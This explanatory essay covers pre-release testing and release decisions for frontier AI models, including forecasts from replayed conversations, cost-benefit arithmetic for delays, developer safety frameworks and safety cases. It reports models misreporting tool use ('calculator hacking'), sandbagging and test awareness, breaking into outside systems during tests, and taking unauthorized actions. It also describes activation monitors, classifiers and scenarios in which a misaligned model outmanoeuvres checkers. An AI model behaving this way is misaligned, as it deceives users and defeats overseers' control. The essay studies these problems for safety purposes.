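One partial check is to drop every case where either model said it suspected a test and compare the rest, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. This leaves in cases where a model suspected a test but didn't say so, and the remaining cases may be easier or less tempting than those dropped. A more thorough solution is to give the model real tasks.

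### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has published work on tests made from real user traffic since December 2025. The method is simple in outline. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the researchers:

1. take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user;
2. have the candidate model write the next reply;
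3. run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking;
4. fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs, which gives the forecast;
5. apply the same procedure to real conversations after release, and compare.

The last step distinguishes this method from other benchmarks. A conventional safety test might show that a model fails 30% of deliberately difficult prompts, but that figure doesn't measure how often users will meet the failure. A replay gives an estimate of that rate, which can be checked after release. In a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, the researchers argue that, alongside the traditional tests, safety tests should be forecasts that developers score after release. They add that OpenAI has already used the results in decisions about deployment.

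The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing banned sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

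As the researchers hoped, evaluation awareness was also about as common in the replay as in real use. When GPT-5.2 replied to its own past conversations, the detector classified 5.12% as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Metagaming was also about as rare as in real use, at 0.076%.

### How good the forecasts were

A developer most needs to know whether a problem will become more or less common. When a problem's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For 13 of these changes, there were also forecasts from OpenAI's older tests, which use difficult prompts that previous models had handled badly. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases and the older tests in 7, which is about as accurate as guessing.

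The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. That is accurate enough to tell a problem affecting one reply in 1,000 from one affecting one in 100,000, but too rough to check a limit as tight as the one suggested earlier for unreported obstacles.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A service with 1.2 billion replies a week would have about 420,000 cases a week instead of the predicted 20,000.

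To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in rates had to come from the test set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference, since corrected, between the replay software and the software behind ChatGPT.

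Assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one takes much less work, and this forecast did about as well on average. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer in 11 of 20 categories, and its average accuracy was no better. This gives some support to people who want to release routine upgrades promptly, since GPT-5.4 behaved like GPT-5.2 in many respects. But the old rates will be wrong when an upgrade changes how often the model misbehaves. The replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

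Replay can also reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for, unlike the old rates or a test of known faults. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's researchers found that their audit would have caught it before release. It is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT over the period, so this success is a single case, tested with hindsight on a fairly common fault. For GPT-5.4 they predicted that no new kind would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and a later audit of real conversations found none. A fault at that rate would still occur about 36,000 times a week in 1.2 billion conversations.

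Sheahan and Carroll (2026) suggest in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that outsiders, who can't replay private conversations, could use public ones. They tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data, and correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. This accuracy is modest, but the method would give a regulator or journalist some way to check a developer's claims.

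### What a replay can't cover

The new tasks people give a more capable model may rarely appear in conversations with the old one. Williams and colleagues forecast only from one GPT-5 model to another, and they warn against treating their results as evidence about large changes in what a model can do. They also excluded business customers, everyone who had opted out of having their data used, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to the people and uses that remained.

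Usage can change even when the model doesn't. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A forecast based on last month's conversations may be out of date by the time the new model reaches users.

The replay also stops after one reply. An audit that looks for flattery can catch a flattering answer, but it can't show whether a user takes the answer seriously, comes back the next day more convinced, and quits a job. The researchers found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting misbehaviour in a single reply, not its effects on people's lives.

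Agents are even harder to test because their actions have lasting effects. If an agent deletes a folder, every later command has to run as though the folder were gone. The developer can't run an unreleased model on the real systems, since it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the response to each command. To make the responses realistic, OpenAI gives this simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services.

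With all this help, the simulation became hard to tell from reality. A judge shown one real and one simulated record of a coding task picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Without the help, it did so only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI used the same approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on employees' tasks, where the figure for Astra was 42.6%. Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of those tasks, compared with 0.76% for the models that did the original work. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the original work came from several models, but an agent's replay still seems easier to recognise than a chatbot's.

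The tasks must also be as long as real ones. After incidents with a model designed to work for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests based on what had gone wrong. It reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging evidence that test results can carry over to use, but OpenAI could build those tests only because it had already used the model internally. For the same reason, a developer can learn things from a limited release that it can't learn from a replay.

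Even a realistic test can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would occur about 120 times in a week of 1.2 billion conversations, but a replay of a million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest that future versions of the test could oversample the conversations where misbehaviour is most likely, then adjust the estimated rate to account for the oversampling. This would make each replayed conversation more informative, provided that dangerous requests resemble ones people have already made.

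## What waiting costs and what it buys

Premise 6 is that further testing would do more harm than it would prevent. No feasible test can rule out every failure, so a safety team can always name something that another month of testing might reveal. A product team can just as easily name people who would benefit from the new model today. To decide whether to wait, the developer has to use a common measure to compare the harm that testing might prevent with the benefits that people would miss during the delay.

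Let $p$ be the chance that the model has a serious flaw that nobody has found, $s$ the chance that further tests would find it, and $L$ the loss if the model ships with it. Let $B$ be the benefit that people forgo for each week of delay. Testing for $t$ weeks pays if

$$p \times s \times L > B \times t$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $p$ is 5%, $s$ is 60%, $L$ is 2 billion dollars and $B$ is 20 million dollars a week. The left-hand side is then 60 million dollars, which justifies up to three weeks of testing. The safety team in the first section wanted a month. Four weeks would cost 80 million dollars, and to justify that, $p$ would have to be at least 6.7%, unless the extra week made the tests more likely to find the flaw.

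Testing breaks even at three weeks, but the best time to stop is earlier. Suppose each further week of testing has a 26% chance of finding a flaw that earlier tests missed, or about 60% over three weeks. The first week is then worth 26 million dollars, the second 19 million and the third 14 million. Each week costs 20 million, so the developer does best to stop after one. A safety team therefore has a much better case if it can fit its most revealing tests into that week than if it asks for a full month.

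Waiting for tests has only downsides if the tests would reveal nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies similar reasoning to the 2023 calls for a pause in AI development. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have had little to study. Today's models can do both, and he now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

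### How a better score changes the answer

A higher benchmark score usually means a higher $B$, because users gain more from the new model, and that favours releasing it sooner. But the score is weak evidence about $p$. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, had good test results despite a serious flaw. A higher score may also mean a higher $L$, because a more capable model can do more damage and people trust it with more. If $B$ doubles in the example, the justified delay falls from three weeks to a week and a half. If $L$ doubles as well, the delay returns to three weeks. So even a large lead over the predecessor doesn't settle whether to keep testing.

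Amodei gives an example of a rising $L$. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months, agents that are more capable but no worse aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The argument doesn't depend on the dates and sums, which are his guesses.

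$B$ is easy to overestimate. Users keep the old model during a delay, so they lose only the difference between the two models, and much of a gain in benchmark score does not carry over to their work. But $B$ can also include safety if the new model misbehaves less than the old one, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra.

### False alarms and harms without a price

Tests sometimes raise the alarm about a sound model. Let $f$ be the chance of that and $C$ the cost of the delay that follows. Testing then pays if

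$$psL > Bt + (1-p)fC$$

Suppose $f$ is 10% and each alarm leads to a four-week investigation that costs 80 million dollars. False alarms then add 7.6 million dollars to the expected cost, so the longest justified test shrinks from three weeks to about 2.6 weeks.

Only 24% of the alarms in this example would be genuine. The developer should still investigate each one, because a 24% chance of losing 2 billion dollars is an expected loss of 480 million, six times the cost of investigating. Reviewers are a more likely source of trouble, because after seeing about three false alarms for every real one, they may start to dismiss alarms without investigating.

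A developer can estimate the cost of refunds and lawsuits, but a death or a user's breakdown has no comparable price, and leaving such harms out amounts to counting them as zero. For very large losses, the difficulty is estimating the probability. If $L$ is 200 billion dollars and the other figures stay the same, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a flaw justifies three weeks of testing, while a 1 in 200,000 chance justifies about five hours. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented disaster well enough to tell those two apart, so the result only reflects the developer's guess. The calculation is much more useful for ordinary faults, which have happened often enough for someone to count them.

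### The case for releasing promptly

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, slow progress would mean many avoidable deaths. But his argument is about years of research, and a month's wait for a slightly better chatbot would probably delay a cure by much less than a month, if at all.

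A more surprising argument against delay comes from people who worry about AI taking over. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from AI Futures Notes, tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and their own internal use. Before release, the post argues, a developer's staff use the finished model for AI research, which helps them build a more capable successor. If the first model has goals that nobody intended, it may pass them on. A safety check when the successor is ready for the public would then come too late, because the successor could appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people checking it.

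If companies delayed deployment, a few of them would have sole use of the best systems. Governments and voters would be reacting to technology several months out of date, and outside researchers would have only weaker models to study.

Some recent evidence supports the point about internal use. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay about Anthropic, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the speed, holding a model back for six weeks opens as wide a gap as twelve weeks did a year ago. Delaying only the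 public release doesn't slow the internal use that is widening the gap.

The part about inherited goals is more speculative. It applies mainly to a model that can do most AI research by itself. Amodei says AI can't yet build its own successor, though he thinks it may soon. A developer can also answer the objection by restricting its staff's use of the model at the same time. Anthropic did so for one model in 2026, but a company under commercial pressure may find it easier to delay a product than to take its best tool away from its researchers.

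Another argument is that companies can use a capable model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers exploit them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considered this typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Organisations without access to such models presumably have similar weaknesses and are slower to find them.

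Public release gives attackers the same help. AI Futures Notes concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but says its effect is unclear over one to five years and likely to be harmful after that. The balance also depends on the type of danger. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without denying much to defenders. Refusing hacking requests would deny defenders more, because they and attackers often ask for the same thing.

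Keeping the public permanently a few months behind would give defenders with early access a constant advantage. The post takes this option seriously but notes that it would have major drawbacks and require discipline. If a developer lost its nerve and released several months of progress at once, society would face a bigger jump than if the models had come out one by one. Regular releases also let people learn from use, and because each step is small, the faults it introduces are easier to trace.

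According to the post, plausibly the strongest reason against prompt release is that rivals can learn from a public model. They can use it for their own research or train their models on its answers, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. Developers can try to block this, as Anthropic has begun to do.

Claude Mythos shows how hard these judgements are. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. According to AI Futures Notes, it would have been better to release Mythos soon after training, because the model didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But far less severe damage could still justify some delay, and the post doesn't estimate how likely such damage was. The delay also didn't fully contain the model, as Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access on the day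 Anthropic announced it.

### Competitive pressure

A developer acting in its own interest may test for much less time than the public would want. Suppose that 15 million of the 20 million dollars a week is business that would go to a rival with an equally good model. Each week of delay then loses the developer 20 million but the public only 5 million, because those customers get much the same help from the rival. Suppose also that half of the 2-billion-dollar loss would fall on outsiders whom the developer never compensates. The developer's own interest would then justify a week and a half of testing, while the public interest would justify twelve weeks. The difference is smaller if users get more out of the model than they pay for it, because delay also deprives them of that extra benefit, which the developer doesn't count.

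Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the American developers from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year, according to ABC News. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. In October 2026, before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, Tech Trenches reports.

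Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a race among unconstrained companies for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst outcomes. He also notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for a slower one, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes researchers at the two companies who fear that executives will choose profits over safety. These fears concern future decisions, and the article doesn't show that either company released a model against its safety team's advice.

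Competition can favour safety. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy barred it from releasing certain models before it had suitable safeguards. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* explains the company's view that this gave it a commercial reason to finish the safeguards early, because delaying a launch would lose it customers. This incentive works only while the company keeps its promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released the same model without meeting an earlier commitment to define its next level of safeguards first. Anthropic replied that it had revised that scheme in 2024. The report doesn't show that competition caused the change, but it does show that a developer can loosen a voluntary commitment on its own.

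In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes another way for safety practices to spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

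Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but thinks the trade-off is bad, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. He also considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate.

If every developer had to wait equally long, none would lose customers to another, and each developer's loss from the delay would fall towards the public's loss. This is the main economic argument for Amodei's proposal that the industry and democratic governments slow down together. The argument doesn't establish how long the wait should be, and it fails if some developers stay outside the agreement.

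### When testing does the damage

Testing can cause harm as well as prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic found three affected organisations after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta disclosed a similar case in August and blamed a misconfigured test that gave the model internet access. In September, Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May.

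In such tests, a model tries to break into computer systems, often with some of its safeguards off, so a gap in the test environment can turn an exercise into a real attack. Each extra week of testing adds to the risk. Suppose a week carries a 1% chance of an incident that costs 100 million dollars. The expected weekly cost of testing then rises from 20 million to 21 million dollars, and the longest justified test falls from three weeks to about 2.9. With these invented figures, sealing the tests properly would make more sense than running fewer of them. Releasing the model early wouldn't remove the danger, since a model that oversteps its limits in a test may well do so in use.

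Incidents also interrupt safety work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported one such halt in September, and Exame (2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave models internet access. While a test is suspended, the developer must either release the model knowing less about it or wait longer for the results.

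### What the developers held back in late 2026

By November 2026, some employees were arguing about whether their companies should ever release certain models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. People also disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem of control at all.

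The account doesn't name any model that either company had decided never to release, and it gives no failure rates. Releases had also continued. Exame points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol a week earlier and began adding a version of Sol for everyday conversation to ChatGPT the day before the Axios report.

Keeping such models internal would mean losing large benefits. With help from an unreleased research version of Claude, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. According to Exame, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, tools for checking proofs by computer, said they had formally verified it. A developer can share some of this benefit without releasing the model by publishing proofs that others can check. But most users want help with their own work, which published results can't give them.

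An internal model still carries risk. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use. AI Futures Notes takes a similar position.

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei published the second part of his essay, and news reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. ABC News reported a delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week pause in releasing the company's latest model. Scripps News reported delays to both release and training. Amodei's own words, which Johnson quotes, and the summary of the essay by Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, show three separate holds:

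| What Anthropic held | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

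The six weeks apply only to pretraining. Models already on sale stayed available, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Pausing release widens the gap between internal and public models, while limiting internal deployment makes that gap matter less. Delaying pretraining holds up the next generation for everyone, inside and outside the company, so it comes closest to what AI Futures Notes recommends.

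Anthropic is using the time for more than tests. Mathur reports that it is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, after dozens had already moved, and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Such work can be worth the delay even if it finds no hidden flaw. In the invented example, cutting $p$ from 5% to 2.5% would save 50 million dollars, enough to justify two and a half weeks of delay.

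Amodei calls the holds on release and internal deployment "costly delays", but there is no public estimate of their cost in dollars. He said that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months over competitors when it delayed Mythos earlier. The new delay may set progress back by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues. According to Rojas, Amodei says in a footnote that this research will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

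Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes, so the rise isn't good evidence that the delay did the company no harm. Tech Trenches also raises a better objection, that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, so the announcement was partly old news. However, a false disclosure to investors carries legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

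Independent evaluators inside the company could check some of this. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz doubts that they have all the access promised, since companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Other critics think delays of this size don't address the main problem. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how the company would find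 out that it was wrong.

Amodei says he will extend the pretraining delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. For now, Anthropic decides what counts as enough progress. Amodei wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

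## The rules by which developers decide on release

Several AI developers have published policies that set out when they will hold a model back. In an early arrangement of this kind, in place by 2023, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft board had to approve any release above a certain level of capability. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. Today's policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elements these policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing and a procedure for updating the policy.

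OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework compare as follows:

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use an old one, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability | A regular report on all models, plus an addition for any much more capable model | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance |
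| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Evidence for release | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | An argument about the overall level of risk | A safety case for each threshold the model has reached |
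| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |

Nobody outside the company can block a release under any of these policies. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend delaying a model's release, but only the board can overrule the chief executive.

### Which dangers count

Under this version of its framework, OpenAI tracks only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions exclude many of the faults discussed so far. For example, the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began rolling out nine days after the date on the framework, fell far short of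 them.

OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each danger it tracks. A model that significantly increases an existing risk is High, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. The exception is AI self-improvement, where High requires only stronger security. A model that creates an unprecedented kind of threat is Critical, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. In biology, High means meaningfully helping someone with basic training make a known weapon. Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. One sign of Critical self-improvement would be OpenAI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

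OpenAI also plans for models that hold back in tests. Its staff must either draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper estimate of it. This works for dangerous abilities but helps little with alignment tests, where the equally cautious assumption would be that the model is faking all its good behaviour.

Google DeepMind sets its early-warning tests to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, which should give the company time to prepare safeguards.

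Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model reached a threshold, the company had to meet a defined standard of protection or pause. Under version 3 of the policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of planned safety work. It also recommends safeguards for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to adopt alone.

The change came partly because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that a model posed a low risk of helping novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer can spend a long time unable to show that a risk is either low or high, and a rule that assumes a clear threshold gives little guidance during that time.

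### When a rival moves first

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Suppose 100 criminal groups want help with an attack, and 80 of them can already get it from a rival's unprotected model. If OpenAI drops its protection, it gives new help to at most 20 groups instead of 100. Counting only the new help is sensible for one company making one decision, but if every developer does it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

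The reasoning also fits misuse much better than accidents. If a rival's agents break into networks without being told to, a break-in by OpenAI's agents is no less harmful and adds to the total damage.

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it made the broader argument that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, according to policy text quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic now considers a pause mainly when it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

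These clauses reintroduce premise 6, that waiting would do more harm than it prevents, in a form that a company can apply when the pressure to release is greatest. OpenAI's conditions are more useful because outsiders can check at least two of them, the public announcement and the comparison with the rival.

### What a high score does under these policies

Under the formal conditions of the three policies, high capability scores are only ever a reason for more testing, and no score on a coding or science benchmark satisfies any condition for release. Google DeepMind reassesses a model when its performance improves materially, because the old argument for its safety may no longer hold. OpenAI does the same when an update turns out much more capable than expected.

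A model is easier to release if it scores low on dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires no special safeguards before launch if the model stays below the High threshold in every category. OpenAI then has to rely on its other tests to find any faults in the model's honesty or manners.

A developer can also offer a model to certain people because of its high score. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The customers wanted the model for the same ability that earned it the Critical rating. The rating determined which safeguards OpenAI needed, but OpenAI released the model because it was useful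 to defenders.

### GPT-6 Astra under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

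OpenAI was right to act before it was sure. A developer that waits for proof that a model is Critical may already have spent weeks running it with the wrong protection. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, shortly before, OpenAI had not been monitoring another model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule based on an estimate of capability fails in the same way when the estimate is too low.

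From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all of Astra's tool use. Its new classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. They add roughly 20% to the computing cost.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the tests that determined the rating. Besides getting a perfect score on ExploitBench, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities while working through OpenAI's newer set of 20. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began the rollout two days later.

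OpenAI had been preparing for this rating for 25 days, so the two days were less rushed than they look. It is harder to tell whether the company followed its own rule. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place.

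This seems compatible with the wording, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified the standard. But version 2 doesn't set out what the standard should contain. OpenAI had to write it while the model's release was pending, and then judged that Astra had met it.

OpenAI names two dangers in the announcement that the safeguards had to cover: criminals using the model and the model acting without permission. To address the first, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round the rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would have to get past separate classifiers, and OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber features. To address the second, it cites Astra's better record of staying within limits and monitors that can stop a task. OpenAI doesn't give a combined failure rate for these safeguards or a figure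 for how low that rate would have to be.

By then OpenAI had also seen the early version of the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Astra misbehaved in 12% of runs. The company could reasonably answer that its monitors and classifiers would stop such attacks in ordinary use. But outsiders have no standard fixed in advance by which to judge that answer, so they have to trust OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

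The framework led OpenAI to delay a very capable model and pay for better protection, which is a real achievement for a voluntary rule. Astra's alignment scores favoured a quick release, but its capability scores counted entirely against one.

### Who may change the rules

On 18 August, after the first warning about Astra but before its release, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, it did so because most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. Six months earlier, Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause. Its leaders thought at the time that there was a fair chance of reaching the next, much more demanding thresholds within two years.

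*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal regulation, criticizes letting companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. A company is most likely to want a looser rule when a model has just reached the threshold, which is when the public most needs the rule to hold.

People who supported Anthropic's change reply that nobody can write good rules for systems that don't exist yet. The old policy implied that, at the next level, the company would have to protect its models from government-backed thieves. Supporters saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, while competitors carried on. They also note that Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, and that such policies, as originally conceived in 2023, included an exception for a developer whose rivals rushed ahead.

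They also argue that a policy can do good without being unbreakable. Anthropic's rules on weapons gave many of its teams a common deadline for making its models harder to trick, and the people involved doubt this would have happened otherwise. A commitment that is very burdensome but adds little safety can have the opposite effect, because staff start to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose.

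I find this persuasive as a case for revising rules, but it doesn't explain why the company alone should approve the revision. 

An airline can ask a regulator to change a maintenance rule that no longer makes sense, but it can't grant itself the change.

### Safety cases

OpenAI has also begun to ask for a different kind of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used such arguments in industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

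A safety case differs from a threshold mainly in requiring someone to show that a model is safe before it is released. Under a threshold, a developer can release a model unless tests show that it is dangerous. A test that finds nothing is therefore enough to allow release under a threshold, but it is only one piece of evidence in a safety case.

Four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI give an idea of how such an argument looks. They are that training didn't reward the model for working against its developers, that strong tests can't provoke it into doing so, that it has never tried during internal use, and that its reasoning would give it away if it did. If the argument needs all four claims and each has probability $P_i$, the chance that all of them hold is at least

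$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{4}(1-P_i)$$

If an argument for release needs four claims to be true, 90% confidence in each guarantees only 60% confidence in the whole argument, while 99% guarantees 96%. The claims also depend on one another. If the model could misbehave without its reasoning revealing it, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence of safety. Developers can see such dependencies when the argument is written down, but not from a table of scores.

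OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's.

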